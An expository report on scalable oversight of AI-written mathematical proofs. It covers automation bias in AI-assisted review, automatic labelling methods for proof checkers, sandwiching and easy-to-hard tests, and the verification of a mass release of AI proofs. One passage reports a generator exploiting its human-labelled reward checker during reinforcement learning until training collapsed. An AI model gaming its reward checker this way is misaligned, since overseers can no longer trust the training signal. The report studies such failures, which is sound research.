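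The OpenAI experiments suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers with help made about 50% more criticisms than unaided labellers. But they took about as many from the model as unaided labellers found in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Some may have stopped searching, but others may have found their own points already on the model's list.

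A wrong suggestion can do more harm than an omission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

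| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap may reflect the benefit of correct suggestions.

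More recent work also suggests that experts gain less from help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggested diagnoses of rare blood diseases improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot mistakes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, which limited both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

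### Evidence instead of verdicts

The kind of help matters a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested nine kinds with people recruited online to check facts in AI-written sentences. *Human-AI Complementarity* focuses on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When the AI's verdict was right, people were correct 71.3% of the time without help and about 86% of the time when they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people given the same help were significantly less accurate than people working alone.

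Showing only search results and quotations from sources avoided this. Accuracy was 79.3% where the AI was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. A debate format, with one argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that evidence helped: people checking AI answers against a document worked faster with relevant passages than with the full text, at about the same quality. A model's explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate.

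Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of the kinds of help studied, explanations were the most effective at getting people to recognise wrong AI answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, which may be why readers could test the explanations. Even so, people recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers.

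Other results suggest that judges gain mainly by accepting correct advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but on those it got wrong the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

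The best form of help can also change as judges improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised fact-checkers, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone. A team that tests AI help on new judges can't assume that it will still help a few months later.

When labels will be used to train a checker, the worst outcome is that every judge repeats the helper's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critiques may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. If judges have to record a verdict before they see any help, they have a reason to read the whole argument first. Comparing that verdict with their final one then shows how often the helper changed their minds.

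## Can a checker be trained without an expert reading the work?

AI help may speed up an expert's reading, but an expert still has to read every proof that gets a label. Developers have tried to avoid this by taking labels from known final answers, repeated checks by models, Lean, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible verdicts.

### Labels from continuations

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can label a step in a solution without anyone reading it. A model finishes the solution from that step several times, and a program counts how often the model reaches the known answer. The model should reach it more often from a sound step than from a wrong one.

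Alibaba's Qwen team tried this on a large scale in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They took about 500,000 problems, generated six to eight solutions to each, and had a model complete every solution eight times from each step. They counted a step as correct if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer.

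But a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step. In the earlier example, the generator's first step for 10 − 2(x − 3) = 6 was 10 − 2x − 6 = 6, which has a sign error. Suppose six of eight completions continue from that step and get x = −1. The other two go back to the original equation, fix the sign error and get x = 5. Two right answers are enough for the wrong step to get the label "correct".

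On hard problems, correct steps also get wrong labels. If a model can finish the problem from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets labelled incorrect. Requiring more successes would catch more wrong steps but also reject more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their checkers got worse as they raised this threshold.

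One study compared continuation labels with a 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts on the same solutions, and with the human labels in PRM800K. The main test was ProcessBench, in which a checker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step is correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, school problems | ProcessBench, olympiad problems | ProcessBench, average of four sets | Right answers, best-of-8 |
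|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model's verdicts | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Continuations worked best on school problems, which the model could usually finish from a sound step. On olympiad problems, the checker trained on them passed 41% of correct solutions and found the first error in 13% of flawed ones. Human labels did best overall, with the fewest examples. But PRM800K, the human-labelled set, also contains different solutions, so only comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the labels.

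The order reverses in the last column, which counts only final answers. A checker that has learned to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer can do well there while accepting bad reasoning. Majority vote scored 66.2%, more than any of the three checkers, so the column is weak evidence for any of them. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at flawed solutions with right answers, a checker trained on an older set of continuation labels found the first error in 3.8% of them, while the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

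To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the continuations and the model's verdicts put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a checker trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the model's verdicts. The team used this filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but later rejected only 22.1% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Those steps came from long answers to open-ended problems, including proofs. Continuations can't label the steps of a proof because there is no final answer to reach.

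### Labels from repeated checking

DeepSeek's automatic method does work on proofs. Shao and colleagues had been using batches of critiques to point out possible problems to their human markers. They realised that reviewing those critiques was the same task as meta-verification, which they had already trained a model to do. In the last two rounds of training, the following procedure replaced the experts' marks:

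1. The checker writes n independent critiques of a proof, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, a model makes m separate assessments of whether the problem is real. The critique stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem stands, the proof gets a 1.
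5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

Suppose one critique has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a proof, and the meta-verification is always right. The chance that at least one of eight independent critiques finds it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If k is 2, the proof has about a 50% chance of being labelled flawed, a 34% chance of being disputed, and a 17% chance of passing as correct. The chance that 64 critiques all miss the flaw is less than one in a million.

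Now suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain a kind of error the checker never notices, and that each critique has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in any of the others. Eight critiques all miss the flaw in 25% of flawed proofs, and 64 critiques all miss it in 10%. More critiques wouldn't lower that figure further. Meta-verification can't find the missed flaws, so these proofs get a label of 1, and the next checker learns to pass them.

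Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, asked gpt-oss-120b to judge research-level proofs, and also whether particular errors named in such proofs were real and serious. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, it scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on named errors. So it makes sense to have one model confirm errors that another has found. But when they repeated whole-proof judgements up to 64 times on undergraduate contest problems, the share of flawed proofs rejected stopped rising, because more judgements can't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

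Nie and colleagues got a larger improvement by splitting each proof into parts, having the model look for errors in the parts and in the whole, and then checking each reported error separately. With at most 5% of correct research-level proofs rejected, this method caught 58% of the flawed ones, while 16 votes on the whole proof caught 36%. The researchers set the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on, so both figures are probably somewhat high. With stronger models, the method also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it.

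Shao and colleagues give very little direct evidence that DeepSeek's automatic labels were right. They write that quality checks "confirmed that the automated labels aligned well with expert judgments", but don't report an agreement rate or the number of proofs checked. Experts gave the finished system's contest proofs good marks, but the system had also learned from expert marks in earlier rounds, so its success doesn't show how accurate the automatic labels were.

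Yang and colleagues reported much more about the labels behind ProofVerifier. Three models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed. The team sorted the proofs into 30 groups by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the way that model was prompted. In successive rounds, people then checked a growing sample from each group. The team discarded a whole group if too few of the models' labels matched the people's verdicts, and by the last round 90% had to match.

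Twelve of the 30 groups failed, even though the models had been unanimous on every proof in them. In the 18 that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a group could pass by luck. The team calculated that the true rate in a group that barely passed could be as low as 79%. Even so, the audit took less than 100 hours, while labelling all the proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

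### Labels from machine-checked proofs

Lean doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it can check only what someone has written in Lean. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used it to label proofs in ordinary prose. They started with about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, mostly from two public collections, and labelled proofs of them as follows:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of prose with Lean code for the same step. It sees no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof.
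2. Lean checks the code. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".
3. A second model reads any error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. If only the code is wrong, the model gets one attempt to repair it. It also discards proofs in which the prose and the code disagree.
4. The checker trains on the prose and the labels, and never sees the code.

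After filtering, the team had 6,370 correct proofs and 4,264 flawed ones, with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

Lean checks the code, so its result is a good label for the prose only if both make the same argument. In the earlier proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, one step claimed that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3 because this holds for n = 2, 3 and 4. Lean code for that step could prove the claim properly by checking each possible remainder when n is divided by 3. Lean would accept the code, and the flawed prose would be labelled "correct" unless the second model detected the difference.

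Sound prose can also come with faulty code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled flawed. The team then removed every proof in which the second model had attributed the failure to something like a misapplied Lean theorem, but the problem remained. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 steps from each of the two largest remaining classes of error, and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. Those two classes make up roughly half of the proofs still labelled flawed. Claude Opus 5 may have missed real errors, but the "incorrect" labels are clearly much less reliable than the "correct" ones.

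The team also tested four commercial models on 200 held-out proofs, and all four mislabelled the same 26. The models might share a weakness, or some of the labels might be wrong. One of the 26 is a proof that any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. Its fifth step is the claim that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose products are squares. Lean rejected the code, and the step is labelled an unjustified assumption.

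But the prose does justify the claim. There are nine primes below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Among more than 512 numbers, two must share a pattern, which makes their product a square. Setting that pair aside and repeating until at most 512 numbers are left gives the stated number of pairs. The gap is in the sixth step, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products, although two pairs can have the same root. The Lean code for the fifth step already counted roots, which may be why the code failed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first marked an error at the sixth step, which looks like the right place, but the test counted their answers as wrong.

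Despite such labels, LeanPRM was useful for training. The team trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same method and number of updates, one on LeanPRM and one on PRM800K. The tests in the table use different scoring, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's held-out proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
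| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are the most convincing because people marked the proofs in both. The benefit was smaller when checkers had to choose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem. The LeanPRM-trained checker chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained checker and 32.4% for a random choice.

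The comparison also doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. LeanPRM consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists of short solutions, so the checker may have improved just from training on proofs. The team could have distinguished between these explanations by training on the same proofs with labels from a model, but did not.

Training on LeanPRM hardly improved results on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is mainly because LeanPRM counts a true but unjustified step as wrong, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. They have not tested this explanation. Sound steps wrongly labelled "incorrect" would also teach a checker to flag an error too early.

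### Formal structure in ordinary language

Lean's library lacks much of the mathematics that researchers use, and translating a research proof into Lean can take experts months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps the prose. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are true. A final step discards objections that are too minor to count.

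In one olympiad solution, the generator proved that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. Later, it treated this result as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages were far apart in the original proof, but the module for the later claim included the earlier result, and the checker caught the mismatch.

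Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, one pass through the modules found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for one reading of the whole proof. Either way, about three quarters of the objections matched a real error. Repeating the whole-proof reading found almost nothing new, while repeating the module checks raised the share of errors found to 71%. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Nie's finding that changing how a model searches helps more than asking it the same question again.

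The method offers no guarantee, because a model both rewrites the proof and checks it. The rewriting can repair a flaw or introduce one, so Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the two versions and correct differences. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, eight runs with a smaller model missed about 40% of the known errors. The team did not train a checker on the method's results, so it's not yet clear how well those results would work as training labels.

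### Labels from a model's own probabilities

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used no known answers, labels or formal proofs. They put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and recorded the probability a 14-billion-parameter model gave each sign. To score a first error at step j, they multiplied the probabilities of a plus after each earlier step by the probability of a minus after step j.

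Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8:

| Possible first error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.05 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.22 |

The model's best guess is that the first error is in step 2. To improve on these guesses, the team put several solutions in one prompt and scored the proposed labels together, so that the labels for earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then trained a copy of the model to propose labels with a high joint score.

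The joint score could be high whenever every solution had the same label, regardless of where the errors were, because a repeated pattern is easy to predict. The team added a correction for this, but the score still measures only how plausible the labels are according to the model, so wrong labels can score well. If the model is consistently wrong about something, nothing in the training will correct it.

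Even so, the trained checker averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same model judging each solution separately. Zhang's team had reached 56.5 with human labels and a smaller model specialised in mathematics. In best-of-8, the checker did as well as an otherwise identical one trained on PRM800K's human labels, with 60.1% right answers against 60.0%. But all ten checkers in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test barely distinguished them.

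The most surprising result came when Gadetsky and colleagues used each checker to reward a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in reinforcement learning. The generator learned to exploit the human-labelled twin and training collapsed within 50 iterations, but training with the unsupervised checker finished with no sign of exploitation. A general-purpose generator of the same size eventually exploited both checkers. The team can't fully explain the difference, and they graded the trained generators on final answers, so the result doesn't show that the generators' reasoning was sound.

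### What people still supply

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. In the methods that have produced training labels, the independent evidence comes largely from decisions that people still make:

| Source of labels | What people still supply |
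|---|---|
| Continuations | Problems with known answers |
| Repeated checking in DeepSeekMath-V2 | Problems, the marking rubric, expert marks in earlier rounds, quality checks |
| Repeated checking in ProofVerifier | Problems, reference solutions, the standard for a correct proof, audits of samples |
| Machine-checked proof | Formal statements, Lean's rules and library, the list of error types |
| A model's own probabilities | Problems and a set of solutions to learn from |

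These choices can matter a lot. Gadetsky's checker learned from PRM800K's solutions without their labels, but OpenAI had selected most of those solutions because they were wrong and looked convincing. DeepSeek's rubric determines whether the checker deducts half a mark for an omitted detail, however many critiques it writes. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question its author intended.

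Spot checks are the main way to find an error that all the automatic judges share, but small checks can easily miss it. If such an error affects 2% of the labels, a random sample of 30 proofs has a 55% chance of containing no examples. An auditor who comes across one must also recognise it. LeanPRM's audits relied on a single model, so they could have missed errors that this model also overlooks.

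All these teams also needed human judgement to test their methods. They used benchmarks that people had labelled, or had experts mark the results. The methods therefore reduced the amount of work experts had to read, but still needed experts who could judge it.

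## How can anyone test a checker on work that experts cannot judge?

To measure a checker's error rates, a developer compares its verdicts with verdicts assumed to be right. For contest proofs, these come from experts, who seem to be wrong at least 5% of the time. The comparison becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. Suppose a checker rejects a proof that two experts have passed. A third expert could probably settle the disagreement within an hour for an olympiad proof by examining the supposed flaw. But if the proof is 200 pages of new mathematics, there may be nobody who can tell whether the checker or the experts made the mistake.

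Researchers therefore test checkers on work where they can get the right verdict some other way, and hope that the result carries over to work where they can't.

### Judges who know less than the experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. The tester picks a task that a model does better than some people and worse than others. The less skilled people judge the model's work with the help the tester wants to evaluate, but they can't consult the experts. The experts then judge the same work. If the less skilled judges reach the experts' verdicts, the help has made up for what they didn't know.

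GPQA's science questions would suit this design, because experts in the field did far better on them than skilled outsiders. A tester could then report how much of that gap the help closes. OpenAI used this kind of measure in its weak-to-strong experiments, with a small model in place of the outsiders.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early trial by Bowman and colleagues (2022) of the simplest kind of help, chatting with a language model. People answered multiple-choice questions, some on academic subjects and some on long passages. Those who chatted with the model did better than both the model alone and people without it. In Xu's later study, however, people with help did no better than the model on questions where the model had low confidence, so the benefit may be small where a developer most wants a second opinion.

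Sandwiching can show that a method works when someone else knows what the judge does not. It is less clear whether that result applies to judges at the limit of human knowledge. A non-chemist often lacks a fact that a chemist could explain in a minute, but a mathematician reading a new 200-page proof may need ideas that nobody has explained yet.

The design also needs experts who are better than the model, and these are getting harder to find. TheoPhysEval corrected several of its physicists' solutions after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them. If the physicists had marked the model's work without rechecking their own, the test would have counted its right answers as errors.

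### Training on easy work and testing on hard work

In an easy-to-hard test, a developer trains the checker on problems that people can judge well, then tests it on harder problems with known answers. Good results on easy problems can be very misleading. For example, the Qwen team's step checker did well on ProcessBench but badly on Hard2Verify, which is harder.

Nie and colleagues ran this kind of test on their method's validator, the model that decides whether a reported error is real and serious. They trained it on contest proofs, then tested it on research-level proofs from First Proof. The table shows the share of flawed proofs the method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

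| Proofs | Untrained validator | Trained validator |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| First Proof | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Training cut the share of flawed contest proofs that the checker accepted by about two thirds, from 29.6% to 10.4%. On research-level proofs, it cut the share by only a tenth. The 70.4% is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 14 points when the team resampled the model's judgements, but the difference between the two rows is large. A developer who had only contest proofs to test on would have expected the training to help far more on research proofs than it did.

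A tester can plot how fast a checker gets worse across several levels of difficulty, then extend the line past the hardest level with known answers. The extended line is only a guess, because the checker may not keep getting worse at the same rate.

### Solutions with known errors

A test can also use flawed solutions in which experts have already identified the error. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions for this purpose. They kept the examples that expert annotators had marked as reliable, meaning the question and the answer choices were unambiguous.

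| Dataset | Contents | Reliable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical exam questions | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions to science questions, and flawed ones written by experts | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written solutions, correct and flawed, to questions that apply theorems | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against the correctness of programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
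| CELS | Model-written answers on law, surgery and Lojban, with a label on each sentence | 372 of 452 |

Lojban is a constructed language that very few people can read, so it should be easy to find judges who lack the expertise.

A checker must label each solution correct or incorrect and explain any error. A second model then compares the explanation with the expert's. In part of Python650, the checker must find the flaw in an argument that reaches the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons.

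Recchia and colleagues tested eight models and found that their ability varied widely. They suggest that a model that does badly on one of the datasets could stand in for the weak judge in a sandwiching experiment, with a better model as the generator. Experts outscored every model on some tasks. But for the GPQA and TheoremQA sets, the "expert baseline" came from OpenAI's o3, which saw both the correct and the flawed solution and had to locate the first error. This baseline measures how often o3 agreed with the solution's author, not how well a human expert would do.

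The filtering removed 30% of the medical examples and 38% of the Lojban ones, leaving the cases that experts could settle. This makes the test cleaner but less like work that experts can't judge, which limits what the datasets can show.

### Two days of grading at Harvard

First Proof, the set of research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems, comes closer to the limit of what experts can judge. The organisers ran a pilot in February 2026 and a larger round with stricter rules in June. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the organisers paid expert graders for the second round, and that the graders met at Harvard for two days. Journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

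The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, roughly what a journal means by "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so Howlett gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's as four or five. With only ten problems, one borderline verdict moves a score by ten percentage points. More time might not have settled these cases, because graders can agree on what is wrong with a proof and still disagree about how easy it would be to repair.

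Nie's and Barkallah's teams tested their checkers against First Proof's expert judgements, including any mistakes the graders made.

### The 722 manuscripts

The problem of scale became obvious on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

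Published counts of how many proofs Lean had checked differ. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said only that it was sharing formal versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives 300 results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an attack on the release by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, gives 162 papers. The counts may use different units, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 problems. Either way, more than half of the manuscripts had no machine check when OpenAI released them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

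There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts a mathematician has read from beginning to end. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published four days after the release, reports that the number of withdrawals was still three and that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which it calls normal for new mathematics. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts. The share that contains a mistake could be much higher, because this figure covers only mistakes found within four days.

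Some mathematicians could quickly understand parts of the release. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. Other manuscripts need work before many people can read them. Later in October, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them, and asked for volunteers to review them by subject.

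### Does a machine-checked proof need a reader?

DeMillo and Lipton think the release rests on a misunderstanding of what a proof is. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. A program reports only whether a proof is verified, which explains nothing. In their view, a machine proof that nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They also argue that proofs now take almost no effort to produce with AI, while human attention remains scarce, so a large release forces mathematicians to work as unpaid moderators for a company.

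*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) argues, by contrast, that once people have agreed on a formal statement, a program can check whether a proof establishes it, and a referee has nothing to add on that question. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and an outsider to mathematics, had submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof and suggested writing it in Lean. To do so, Fukui had to state one claim separately, which revealed that the manuscript had never proved it.

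An older case also supports Fukui. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. In 2014 Hales's team finished a version that a computer program checked, which settled what the referees could not.

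Many mathematicians accept machine checks as evidence that a result is true, but also want people to understand the proof. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Terence Tao's proposal that a proof no human can properly explain should count as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, welcomes the October results and gives one reason to keep human understanding central: he expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas to find further uses for them.

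Much of this dispute is about the purpose of mathematics. Someone testing a checker only needs to know whether a proof is right, and machine checking can establish that without a human reader. DeMillo and Lipton's point about scarce attention matters most for manuscripts that Lean hasn't checked, because people still have to read those.

They also object that Lean is software and can have bugs. They cite a series of faults, found partly by AI agents, that let Lean accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A separately written checker missed the error too. The response has been to use more and better checkers. According to Fukui, several independently written programs accepted the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept false proofs.

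Machine-checked results could also help to test checkers that read ordinary prose. LeanPRM already takes its labels from Lean, but it needs the prose and the code to make the same argument. Refuted conjectures avoid this difficulty, because once Lean has confirmed a counterexample, any argument that the conjecture is true must contain an error, even if nobody can find it. A tester could have a generator write persuasive false proofs of the conjecture and count how many the checker accepts. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, so testers would have plenty of material. The test would need a checker that hasn't seen the counterexample, since one that has could reject the arguments from memory. It would measure only false acceptances, and only on arguments for false statements.

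### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

A small change in a problem's meaning can change its answer. Take the equation 10 − 2(x − 3) = 0, whose only solution is x = 8. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 12 is 0. If someone writes the equation with x as a natural number, then x = 9 also solves it, and so does every larger number. Lean would accept a proof that the equation has infinitely many solutions, which is true of the equation as written in Lean but not of the one intended.

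This happened with a research problem in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Tao pointed out at the time that Erdős had stated the problem in several papers and left out a key condition in some of them. The formal statement also lacked that condition, and this version of the problem turned out to follow from a known result. Lean had correctly verified the proof of the easier version, but the harder problem was still open.

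DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the danger with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. Euler had ordinary solids such as cubes in mind, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside it. Mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition that excluded such cases. If a formal statement used too broad a definition, the formula would be false and no proof could pass. Too narrow a definition is more dangerous, because the proof passes and the theorem covers less than its readers think.

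How much work it takes to check a formal statement depends on how many new definitions it needs. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before the proof existed, and two independent tools confirmed that it was the statement proved. Leech and colleagues make a similar point about one of OpenAI's most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. Its paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the library's own definition of the function, so an expert can read it with great care. A conjecture in a newer field may need pages of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that, for the release as a whole, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

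### Choosing which proofs experts should read

When proofs have no machine check, a checker can at least reduce the number that experts have to read. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for this job. It limits how many valid proofs the checker may discard, then tries to reject as many flawed ones as possible. Discarding a valid proof is the worse error because it may lose a discovery, while passing a flawed one wastes some of an expert's time.

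OSVerify works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and splits each part again, unless a part is already too small to divide.
2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text in view.
3. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, as unreal, minor or serious.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" judgements that any one error received.
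5. The method rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer sets so that at most, say, 5% of valid proofs are lost.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 20 are valid. A checker that rejected all of them would be 98% accurate and completely useless, so accuracy is the wrong measure. A better one is how many proofs experts must read for each valid proof they receive. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then

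proofs read per valid proof = 1 + (1 − v) × a / (v × (1 − r))

The table uses the rates that Nie's team measured on First Proof with gpt-oss-120b as the checker. Each filter wrongly rejects one of the 20 valid proofs. The last row shows a hypothetical filter that rejects 99% of flawed proofs.

| Filter | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs passed | Total to read | Read per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
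| None | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 628 | 19 | 647 | 34 |
| OSVerify | 412 | 19 | 431 | 23 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 369 | 19 | 388 | 20 |
| Imaginary filter | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1.5 |

Experts would have a third less to read with OSVerify than with voting, but more than 95% of what they read would still be flawed. If each proof took two and a half hours, as in *Hard2Verify*, the 431 proofs would take almost 1,100 hours, and research proofs would presumably take longer.

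Experts' mistakes also matter more when so few proofs in the pile are valid. The agreement rate in the Open Proof Corpus is consistent with judges missing the flaw in about 8% of flawed proofs. At that rate, the readers of OSVerify's pile would accept about 33 of the 412 flawed proofs and at most 19 valid ones, so almost two thirds of the proofs they accepted would be flawed. The real share could be higher, because people may also find it harder to see the flaws that the checker missed.

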